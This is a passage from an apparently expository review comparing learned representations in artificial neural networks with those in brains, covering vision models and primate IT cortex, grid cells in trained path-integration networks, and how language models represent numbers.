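The third comparison was between the parts of a picture that people and networks use to identify an object. Volunteers played a game in which they highlighted the regions of a photograph that helped to identify the object, and the researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best network captured about 50 per cent of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks did much worse, partly because they relied on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the same regions as people, the networks' match with monkey IT also improved. The networks learned which regions to use from human data, but they were not trained directly to match monkey neurons.

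Off-the-shelf networks differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes the cause of the decline hard to identify. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying their size, their design and the number of photographs. They compared them with recordings from 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2, 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT. A separate behavioural score measured whether a network confused the same objects as primates do. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve to each score, with *C* standing for the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

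neural score = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06)

The curves give these values as the computing grows a thousandfold at each step.

| Operations in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

As models scale up, their behaviour keeps becoming more primate-like, but their neural score levels off below 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that these trends may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The neural score averages normalised correlations over four areas, so 0.48 is not equivalent to the "half of the variance" reported for IT.

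Linsley and colleagues found a decline, but Gokce and Schrimpf, who controlled how their networks were trained, found a plateau. Perhaps something about the way engineers train recent networks makes them less brain-like. But when Linsley and colleagues compared the more accurate networks, none of the factors they tested, including size, design and training data, explained the differences.

In the controlled experiments, training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match with the brain, and training on photographs of places improved it less than training on a broad range of objects. The contravariance principle predicts the weak result for digits, since recognizing them is an easy task, but the result could also arise because digits lack most of the statistics of natural images. Labels mattered less, since networks trained without them reached a similar plateau. These networks learned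 to represent altered versions of the same photograph similarly. The match is therefore hard to attribute to human labels.

The design of the network produced part of the match before any learning. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, had fairly high neural scores even with random weights. Transformers started lower and needed more data, but with enough training they reached about the same scores.

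In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) varied the size, training and data of one family of transformers that learn without labels. The largest models trained on the kinds of scenes people normally see were the most similar to human brain recordings. Scale therefore still helps on some measures, at least within one family and when models are compared with human brain scans instead of electrode recordings from monkeys.

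### Networks with the same score

Another difficulty is that very different networks often get similar encoding scores, especially, as Bosch and colleagues note, when researchers allow a flexible mapping between the network and the brain. A regression that can select and reweight any of thousands of units can produce a good score even if the network and the brain work differently.

A stricter test is to use a network to control neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared two versions of the same image classifier that predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. For each recording site, the researchers used each network to alter images so that its predicted neural response rose or fell by set amounts, then showed the images to the same monkey the next day. The two networks differed greatly in how well they controlled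 the responses. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) likewise describes leading models that seemed equally good until researchers used them to control neurons.

Another approach is to compare parts of a network with brain regions that have a known speciality. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* examined network units that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. On a shared set of pictures, their responses matched those of the corresponding human regions less closely than one person's region matched another's. Even for the best network, the correlation was lower than the correlation between people by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. Across the networks, face units resembled the human face area less than several human regions with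 different specialities resembled one another. A shared preference for faces is thus a fairly weak similarity if the network unit and the human region respond differently to everything else.

### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding score also does not fall when the network contains features that the brain lacks. Suppose a network has three unrelated units with activities *x*, *y* and *z*, and a brain has two neurons with activities *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. The network predicts both neurons perfectly, so its encoding score is 100 per cent. In the other direction, half the sum of the neurons gives *x* and half their difference gives *y*, but nothing in the brain predicts *z*, so the average score is 67 per cent.

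Muzellec and Kar (2025) applied this test to macaque IT and to image classifiers in *Reverse Predictivity*, the final version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the pictures included 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs, faces and planes, against various backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or artistic variations. An earlier conference abstract by the same two researchers, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), used recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques.

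The calculation is the usual regression run in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) gives a version that corrects each score for noise. If repeated measurements show reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, a raw correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.3/√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.5, which means 25 per cent of the variance is explained. The forward score (*F*) averages the result over neurons, and the reverse score (*R*) averages it over network units. A combined score, 2*FR*/(*F* + *R*), penalises imbalance. With *F* = 50 and *R* = 20, it is about 29, whereas an ordinary average would be 35.

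Muzellec and Kar found that networks explained about 50 per cent of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) neurons, but that the neurons could not predict many of the same networks' units. When they used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, the scores were similar in both directions. They conclude that networks contain dimensions that the monkey brain does not use.

The comparison could overstate the difference, because researchers can record every unit in a network but only a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT. A few hundred electrodes might miss some of what IT encodes, even if the network were a perfect copy of it. The symmetry between monkeys does not fully answer this, since electrodes sample both brains sparsely. But the network units that could be predicted from IT also predicted human and macaque behaviour better than the other units did, and there is no obvious reason why gaps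 in the recordings alone would produce that difference.

Adversarial training provides further evidence that the mismatch is real. Tiny changes to an image, chosen to mislead a network, can make it mistake one object for another, though people hardly notice them. In adversarial training, engineers add such images to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, reports Muzellec and Kar's finding that networks trained this way have higher reverse scores. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks learn many brittle features that help with the training images but don't generalise, and that brains are under more pressure to avoid such features.

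In this case, changing a constraint changed the likeness, as the argument for convergence requires. The network that best matched the human maps in Linsley and colleagues' study had also undergone adversarial training. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, however, adversarial training raised the overall score only as much as would be expected from the additional computing, given the existing curve. Adversarial training may help mainly by removing features the brain lacks, an improvement that a forward score does not measure.

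Small image changes can also disturb neurons in the brain. In *Adversarially Trained Neural Representations May Already Be as Robust as Corresponding Biological Neural Representations*, Guo and colleagues (2022) designed such changes to disturb the responses of individual neurons in monkeys. The neurons were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. Brains therefore seem to face only limited pressure to be robust, and a network would not become more brain-like by resisting every possible disturbance.

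### A small shared core

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with Muzellec and Kar's. They found that networks with different designs, tasks and starting weights shared a set of dimensions, meaning independent directions in which a representation varies. The shared dimensions also best matched human brain scans. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

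Mineault attributes the conflict to how the two studies weight dimensions. Chen and Bonner used PCA and RSA, which depend mostly on the dimensions that vary the most, whereas reverse prediction can also detect those that vary very little. Suppose a network has five units with a variance of 10 that the brain shares, and 95 units with a variance of 0.1 that it doesn't. The five account for 84 per cent of the total variance, so they dominate the distances that RSA compares. But the reverse score is low, because it counts every unit equally and only five of the 100 have a match. Both results can therefore be true of a network that shares a few dimensions with the brain and has many of its own.

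This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) split the representations of 162 networks into interpretable dimensions. Dimensions found in many networks mostly concerned kinds of object, while those found in few concerned lower-level visual properties. But the rarer dimensions contributed as much as the common ones to the distances within each network, which does not fit the idea that private dimensions contribute little. The study did not use PCA, so its results are not directly comparable with the PCA results.

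*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* also strengthens the case that the shared dimensions are due to the visual world. The more widely a network's dimensions recurred in other networks, the better it predicted macaque IT (a correlation of 0.74). The shared dimensions predicted both IT and people's similarity judgements better than the private ones did. However, networks trained on specialised visual tasks had few shared dimensions. Among these networks, tasks concerned with meaning produced more of them than tasks concerned with geometry or two-dimensional image properties.

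The human brain uses more than ten dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) aligned brain scans from different people and found shared dimensions whose variances spanned a very wide range. Methods that concentrate on the largest dimensions miss most of this range. The cortex therefore has many small dimensions, and a network's private dimensions may differ from these rather than simply add to them.

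Mineault points to work on how variance falls across dimensions as another way to compare vision networks with the visual cortex. Stringer and colleagues recorded mouse V1 in 2019 and ranked the dimensions of its activity from most to least variable. The variance of the *N*th dimension was proportional to about 1/*N*^α, with α close to 1, so the tenth dimension varied about a tenth as much as the first. They proved that if the variance fell any more slowly, tiny changes in an image could dominate the response. If it fell faster, the neurons could carry less information. Their theory predicts a steeper fall for simpler sets of images, and they confirmed this in mice. The constraint is a compromise between detail and stability, and it predicts a value of α that researchers can check in networks as well as brains.

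### The debate over the remaining gaps

In November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on what such results mean for the study of the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether an explanation must include the body.

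Mineault starts from the Platonic representation hypothesis and treats convergence between capable networks and brains as the default. On this view, the differences between them are more interesting than the similarities because they may reveal constraints specific to brains. The gaps Mineault lists include the half of the variance in IT that networks have failed to explain for about ten years and the differences in geometry that Muzellec and Kar found. If the hypothesis held exactly, neuroscientists could wait for better AI, but on these measures vision networks and brains are not on course to converge, which makes convergence a questionable default. Bosch and colleagues would expect such gaps. As an example, they cite the tendency of ordinary vision networks to rely on texture where people rely more on overall shape.

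The Transmitter reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on a different kind of model, networks trained on large amounts of brain data, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink have released or begun building such models in 2026. These models may well predict neural activity better than any image classifier. But their likeness to the brain would come from the recordings they were trained on, so a high score would not be evidence of convergence, even if the models were useful for experiments.

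*Breaking the jar*, an article in The Transmitter, argues that brain models need a body and should include feedback, biomechanics and modularity, which it identifies as features of animal intelligence. Labeling still photographs doesn't require a network to control eye movements, reach for objects or deal with the results of its own actions. If those demands shape IT, adding them to a network's training should help it predict the responses that image classifiers now miss.

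## Grid cells in brains and in trained networks

A moving animal also has to keep track of where it is. In 2005 Torkel Hafting, May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues described grid cells, neurons in the rat's medial entorhinal cortex that each fire at places forming a triangular lattice across the floor. The lattice is often called hexagonal because each point has six equally near neighbours. The hippocampus, which exchanges signals with this area, contains place cells, many of which fire in only one or a few places. A bare box contains no triangular pattern, so a grid cell, unlike an edge detector, does not simply match a pattern in the animal's surroundings.

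The usual explanation is path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark can work out that the starting point is 5 metres away. DeepMind (2018) notes that mammals commonly rely on this ability in darkness and in unfamiliar places.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why a lattice would help the brain track location. With place cells, the active cell and the step taken determine which cell should fire next, but every location needs its own cell. Combinations of cells that each fire at several scattered places can distinguish more locations, but the brain would have to learn a separate update for each combination. Grid cells come in groups called modules, whose members share one lattice shifted to different positions, so wherever a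 given cell is firing, the same step north leads to the same next cell.

Suppose a corridor has 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11. One module has three cells, numbered 0 to 2, that repeat every three positions, and another has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, that repeat every four. At position 7, cell 1 is active in the first module and cell 3 in the second, the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. One step forward activates cells 2 and 0, the code for position 8. Together, the seven cells distinguish all 12 positions, which would take 12 cells if each position had its own. Each module updates without information from the other.

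### The 2018 networks

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output an animal's coordinates from its speed and direction, penalising high activity and large weights. Some units came to fire at points on a lattice, while others fired along walls or in bands, as some entorhinal neurons do. The lattices were roughly triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas but rectangular in square ones, whereas rats usually have triangular lattices even in a square box. Cueva and Wei suggested that rats raised in a single square box might develop square lattices too.

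Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a larger network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal head direction. Of the 512 units in the layer before the output, 129 (25.2 per cent) resembled grid cells. Their lattice spacings clustered around three values, each about 1.5 times the last, much as in rodents. Across 100 retrainings, an average of 23 per cent of the units resembled grid cells. The researchers concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

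The retraining showed that the result did not depend on a particular random start. However, grids appeared only when the design included regularisation such as dropout, which here silenced half the units in that layer at random at each step. Banino and colleagues reported this themselves and compared dropout to noise in the nervous system.

### Why a lattice forms

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They also found that the DeepMind units were no more grid-like than blurred random noise on the usual measure, a grid score that rates how well a map of a unit's activity matches itself when rotated 60 degrees.

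Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular triangular lattices by preventing negative activity in the hidden units and giving the simulated place cells used as the training target a centre-surround shape. These cells had high activity at the centre and activity below baseline in a ring around it.

The theory leaves out movement and asks only which pattern of activity would best reproduce the target. Let *g* list one unit's activity at every position in the arena, and let *P* be a table of the target cells' activity at the same positions. The best *g* minimises

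‖*P* − *gg*ᵀ*P*‖² + *σ*(*g*), subject to *g*ᵀ*g* = 1.

The first term measures how badly the unit reproduces the target through one layer of weights, and the second penalises negative activity. The first term depends only on how similar the target's activity is at each pair of positions. If that similarity depends only on the distance between the positions, the best patterns are combinations of plane waves (regular stripes across the floor). This leaves open which stripe spacing works best.

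A simple target is a Gaussian bump of width 1. Subtracting a bump twice as wide with the same total activity gives it a surround. The table shows how strongly waves of each frequency contribute to the target with and without the surround, where a higher frequency means narrower stripes.

| Frequency | Gaussian target | Centre-surround target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
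| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The strongest wave in the Gaussian target has frequency zero, so activity is constant and there is no pattern. The strongest wave in the centre-surround target has a frequency near 1. Waves of that frequency can run in any direction, so many of them are equally good, as is any mixture of them.

If the best spacing is large relative to the arena, only a few waves fit, mostly parallel to the walls, and they combine into a square lattice. If the spacing is small, many waves fit and the mixtures are irregular. The penalty on negative activity then favours three waves at 120 degrees, which add up to a triangular lattice. Two perpendicular waves that each vary between −1 and 1 sum to between −2 and 2. Three such waves at 120 degrees, with their peaks aligned, sum to between −1.5 and 3, so the negative parts are shallower.

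### Eleven thousand networks

In 2022 Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often training networks on path integration produces grids (*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*). They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, training algorithm and target. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids, even by a lenient criterion that counted a network as a possible success if a single unit had a high enough grid score.

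Schaeffer and colleagues do not give an overall percentage of networks that formed grids. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because they concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, and a wider search would probably have found a lower share. Among 1,086 networks whose centre-surround targets lay in the range where the theory predicts lattices, only one, about 0.1 per cent, scored as well as networks trained with the target that worked best. Two networks with the same settings as that one but different random starts scored poorly.

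Whether grids formed depended mostly on the training target. Networks trained to output coordinates or simple Gaussian bumps learned the task without forming grids. The target that produced grids was a difference of softmaxes, a centre-surround shape in which the two bumps have equal totals. Earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used softmaxes. With equal heights, the wider bump in the example above would have four times the total of the narrower one, so the constant would dominate again.

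Real place cells have no such surround. Their firing fields also vary in width, and many cells fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells similar variety, the networks tracked position just as accurately but no longer formed grids. Networks that formed grids almost always had only one module, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers had chosen for the simulated firing fields. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that such networks would almost certainly not have led anyone to predict grid cells before their discovery.

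A high encoding score does not establish that a network and a brain share a representation. Nayebi, Yamins and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks of this kind predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this reflects the flexibility of the regression, because networks with more varied activity scored higher. A control by Sorscher and colleagues lends this some support. They generated random spatial patterns that matched only the means and correlations of rat recordings, and these patterns predicted the neurons about as well as another rat's neurons did.

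### The reply

Sorscher and colleagues replied in 2022. According to their opponents' paper *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Sorscher's group took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already explained why some targets failed. The group also said that grids were robust to the width of the target and that simple Gaussian targets could produce grids with the right settings.

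Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the reply included tests only at widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, whereas grids were highly sensitive to width between 8 and 20 centimetres. The new code for Gaussian targets produced square lattices. These vanished when the researchers reduced dropout or changed the learning rate, although the networks still tracked position well.

The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Sorscher and colleagues say in the short summary of their 2023 paper that centre-surround targets are essential, although the paper's highlights mention only path integration and nonnegative activity. They also accept that grid cells alone do not imply path integration, since networks without a movement signal can form lattices too. Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings is a decisive objection, because the brain could use the settings that work.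 They rightly consider the target a more serious problem. The theory explains well when these networks form lattices, but it can explain a rat's grid cells only if something in the rat supplies the same centre-surround signal.

### A narrower claim

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration is necessary for a realistic grid code but not sufficient. They optimised codes for position directly, with nonnegative activity and few neurons, and varied both whether the code had to support path integration and how its accuracy was measured. A linear measure keeps giving credit for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear one gives credit mainly for separating positions that are still hard to distinguish.

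| Measure of accuracy | No path integration | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with scattered fields | Several grid modules |

Every version produced place cells when it had more neurons than positions. The lattice therefore depends on a shortage of neurons as well as on the task, as expected from the general argument about limited resources.

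These results need not conflict with the 11,000 networks. Dorrell and Whittington require a given movement to change the code by the same rule at every location:

*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *W*(Δ*x*)*g*(*x*).

Here *g*(*x*) is the activity of the whole population at position *x*, and *W*(Δ*x*) is a table of weights that depends only on the movement Δ*x*. A network can learn to track position in one small arena without obeying a rule this strict. The rule is also idealised, and Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that separate weights for each movement are not very plausible biologically. Besides their own model, they know of only one in which several modules emerge as the best solution. It comes from Schaeffer, Fiete and others, who used the same measure of accuracy.

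In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 2,048 units to predict its next sensory input instead of the disputed target. The network received partly masked sensory input and its own speed and turning. After training, 307 units resembled place cells and 58 resembled grid cells. The place-like units appeared first, as place cells do in young rats.

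The grids depended on a constraint that Wang and colleagues had imposed, Dale's law, under which a neuron's outgoing connections either all excite or all inhibit. When they removed it, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. The number fell to zero when they let each unit learn a constant offset to its input, which can keep activity low without inhibition. They exclude the offset because it has no clear biological counterpart, but a critic could question that choice because neurons differ in how easily they fire.

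Place cells were a more robust result than grid cells when Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and memory decay. Place cells appeared in nearly all of the networks, whereas grid-like patterns were more common with high noise and failed to form under heavy masking. For this test, Wang and colleagues used a grid-score threshold of 0.1, while Schaeffer and colleagues had used 0.8. Even at 0.3, ten networks that differed only in their random starts averaged 30 grid-like units with a standard deviation of 19, compared with 299 place-like units with a standard deviation of 5.

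The model does make a testable prediction. In an earlier experiment, rats' grid patterns broke up when the animals ran through a maze of narrow corridors. Wang and colleagues predict that place cells will keep their positions in such a maze. The experiment did not report whether they did.

It is also unclear whether the lattices do the same job in networks as in brains. In the brain, some grid cells respond to heading as well as position, and measured connections suggest that these cells shift activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington report that no network trained on path integration has developed this mechanism. In some networks, units with striped patterns do the integration and the network can track position without its grid units, so the lattice may be a by-product of the training target. But Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the most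 grid-like units from their network harmed its tracking much more than removing the least grid-like ones.

### Varying the arbitrary choices

The dispute suggests a test for any claim of convergence. If a shared constraint produces a structure, that structure should survive changes to every choice the constraint leaves open, such as the random start, the learning rate and the form of the target output. If the structure appears with only one kind of target, the target is probably the better explanation. Edge detectors do better on this test than grid cells because they appear under very different training goals.

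Deciding which choices are arbitrary is difficult. Firing rates cannot be negative, so if a lattice disappears when a network's activity is allowed to go negative, that counts in favour of requiring non-negative activity. Dale's law has similar support from biology, but the centre-surround target does not. Researchers need to justify each constraint from what they know about the animal before they see which choices produce grids. Otherwise they can keep adding constraints until the network matches the brain, and they will learn very little from the match about why the brain has that structure.

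## How language models represent numbers

Language models avoid one problem of the grid-cell networks because they are trained to predict the next piece of text, not a signal that researchers designed. But people wrote that text, so any similarity to human representations may be copied from it. Numbers are a good case for telling copying from convergence because people agree on their structure. Experimenters can also change how numbers appear in the text, or write them in another base, and train a new model on the result.

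### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. Many models have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999 and learn an embedding for each. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, put these embeddings in numerical order and looked for patterns that repeat along the line. They used the Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves:

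*F*(ν) = (1/√*N*) Σₙ *e*(*n*) exp(−2π*i*ν*n*).

Here *e*(*n*) is the embedding of the number *n*, *N* is how many numbers there are, and ν is the frequency of the wave, so a wave that repeats every ten numbers has ν = 1/10. The power is the squared size of *F*. It is high at ν = 1/10 if 3, 13, 23 and so on share something that other numbers lack. A spike is a narrow peak in the power.

Every pretrained system in the study had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. These systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (adjustable weights), newer networks of other designs, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from three families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them.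 They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, which makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, but random word pieces agreed much less at the same cutoff.

Such wide agreement is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because the spikes can appear without a model. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in the training text and treated the count as a one-number embedding, which had the same spikes. People write round numbers more often than their neighbours. *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words* (Dehaene and Mehler, 1992) found local peaks in seven languages or cultures at numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. A system that represents little about a number except how common it is will therefore have spikes too, inherited largely from writers who count in tens.

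### Reading the last digit

A more useful representation would let the rest of the network separate numbers that end in 3 from those that don't. Fu and colleagues tested for this with linear probes that predict the remainder after dividing a number by *T*. For *T* = 10 the remainder is the last digit, and for *T* = 2 it shows whether the number is odd or even. They call shared spikes *spectral convergence* and use *geometric convergence* for cases where a linear probe can recover the remainder.

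They prove that without power at period *T* and its harmonics (the shorter waves that fit exactly into *T*), no linear probe can beat guessing. But a spike of any size can exist in embeddings from which a linear probe learns almost nothing. A small version of their counterexample uses the numbers 0 to 99. Let *r* be the last digit and *m* the tens digit, and let the whole embedding be the single value

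*e*(*n*) = *r* + *Bm*.

| Number | *B* = 0.01 | *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 13 | 3.01 | 4 |
| 93 | 3.09 | 12 |
| 12 | 2.01 | 3 |
| 21 | 1.02 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 3 |

With *B* = 0.01, the embeddings of numbers ending in 3 lie between 3.00 and 3.09, well away from those of numbers ending in 2 or 4, so a linear probe can read every last digit. With *B* = 1, the numbers 3, 12, 21 and 30 have the same embedding. The 100 numbers share only 19 values, so no probe of any kind could get the last digit right for more than 19 of them.

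The spike is the same size in both cases. The power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on the distances between the average embeddings for the ten last digits. Each average is *r* + 4.5*B*, so changing *B* moves all ten by the same amount and leaves the total power at 825. However, *B* does change the spread within each group. The variance between the averages is 8.25 and the variance within a group is 8.25*B*², so the ratio of the two is 10,000 when *B* = 0.01 and 1 when *B* = 1. Fu and colleagues' version has 1,000 numbers, which lowers the best possible score for a linear probe to 10.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

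Real networks can fail in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained several networks, most of them with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They scored the probes by

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*),

which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect answers. The transformer scored 85 for the last digit, meaning that the probe was right about 87 per cent of the time, and 96 for odd and even. Gated DeltaNet, a modern network that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward, scored 78 and 95. The LSTM, an older network of that sequential kind, stayed at chance on both tests, even though its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Its ratio of variance between groups to variance within them, measured in the best direction, was about a hundred times smaller.

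Adding residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's scores to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd and even. The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, mattered less. Switching from Muon to AdamW lowered the transformer's last-digit score from 85.4 to 72.1 but raised that of Mamba-2, another sequential network, from 76.7 to 80.1. The last-digit structure is therefore moderately robust by the test that grid cells did badly on. It survived a change of optimiser and appeared in three designs, but an LSTM without residual connections did not develop it from the same text.

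The same transformer scored only 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5, although a number's last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe depends on how the information is laid out. The probe has to treat endings such as 3 and 8 as one group, and their embeddings may lie far apart.

### Changing the text

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer and optimiser fixed and changed the training data. In some runs they limited how many numbers could influence one another, and in others they cut the text into short windows. They also replaced the numbers in a document with a run of numbers from other documents, which kept the number sequences realistic but broke their connection to the surrounding words. In the most drastic change, they replaced each number with a random one while preserving how often each number appeared overall.

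| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No two numbers interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Random numbers, same frequencies | Chance |

The spikes were almost identical in every condition, but the score varied. The surrounding words evidently carry a good deal of information about last digits, perhaps because prices often end in 9 and estimates in 0. Nearby numbers add further information. The model has to combine this information across a stretch of text, whereas the frequency of each number is enough to produce a spike.

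In this case, changing the constraint changes the structure, which most studies of brains and networks cannot show. Models trained on ordinary text may still inherit the structure from humans, since the clues they learn from are habits of human writers. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained transformers from scratch only on addition problems.

In networks trained on addition, the representation of numbers depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. Suppose each token holds three digits. To add 1,700 and 2,600, the network adds 700 and 600, writes 300 and carries 1, so it has to work out a remainder after division by 1,000. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are useful in this calculation because all three numbers divide 1,000. When networks were trained on sums of up to nine digits, probes recovered these remainders nearly perfectly with either optimiser. When every number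 and answer fitted into one token, the network never had to carry. Probes then stayed near chance, and the representation varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights.

The periods in the networks' representations changed with the number base. In six-digit addition, probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were perfect on networks trained in base 10, and probes for periods 3, 5 and 15 were perfect on networks trained in base 15. This is good evidence that the structure comes from the number system and the task, because the networks had no human prose to copy. Base 10 is still a human convention, which acted as a constraint on the network.

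Probes did no better than chance in base 16. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 being a power of 2, whereas modular addition can be split into smaller independent problems when the base is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 2 × 5 or 3 × 5. But in base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the two numbers added are odd or even, so a network could have used that. The explanation also rests on a single failure. If it is right, probes should also fail in bases 8 and 9 and succeed in bases 12 and 14.

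Remainders after division by 7 or 9 are a harder test for models trained on text, because the last digit of a decimal number does not reveal them. The small transformer was near chance on both, as were most of the larger models that Fu and colleagues probed. But DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, scored 84 for 7 and 92 for 9. This result is less likely to be a by-product of round numbers, so its cause is worth investigating.

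There is some evidence that models use these patterns. When Fu and colleagues trained their original transformer further on long addition, it learned much faster than the one that had seen random numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else that can be learned about numbers from text, so the last-digit structure may not explain the whole difference. In a more direct test, Štefánik and colleagues took multiplications and divisions that a model got wrong and pushed its activity towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30 per cent of the multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of the division errors. The models can therefore use the wave pattern, but because the researchers supplied the right answer, the corrections do not show that blurred waves had caused the mistakes. The models tested were also centred on English and had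 fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Models' representation of the size of numbers is the one with a well-known human counterpart, though none of this work compared a network with a brain. Models also represent the months in a circle, which *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces to regularities in which words occur together.

### Weber's law

People can see at a glance that 20 dots are more than 10, but not that 110 are more than 100. Weber's law says that the smallest difference someone can notice is a fixed share of the quantity itself:

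Δ*S* / *S* = *k*.

The constant *k* is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can barely tell 10 dots from 12, or 100 from 120. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* explains that the law covers two familiar effects: numbers are easier to tell apart when they are further apart, and a given difference is harder to notice between larger numbers.

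The usual explanation is that the brain spaces numbers roughly by their logarithms, so that 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* reports this approximate number sense in newborns, various animals and remote cultures, so it cannot come from reading. Weber's law may be less exact than textbooks suggest. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) re-examined data from two studies often cited as model examples of it.

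Efficient coding offers a reason for logarithmic spacing. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, asked how a population of *N* noisy neurons with a total budget of *R* spikes should divide its effort among the values of some quantity *s*. If *p*(*s*) is how often each value occurs, the division that conveys the most information on their measure has

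density of neurons at *s* = *N* × *p*(*s*),

smallest noticeable difference at *s* ∝ 1 / (*N*√*R* × *p*(*s*)).

Common values get more neurons and finer distinctions. The distance between two values on the internal scale is the number of neurons between them, which we find by integrating *p*(*s*). If *p*(*s*) is proportional to 1/*s*, so that 100 occurs a tenth as often as 10, the integral is log *s* and the scale is logarithmic. The smallest noticeable difference is proportional to 1/*p*(*s*), and therefore to *s*, which is Weber's law. Beyond numbers, Ganguli and Simoncelli found the theory consistent with data on three visual and two auditory features, including the orientation of edges and the pitch of sounds.

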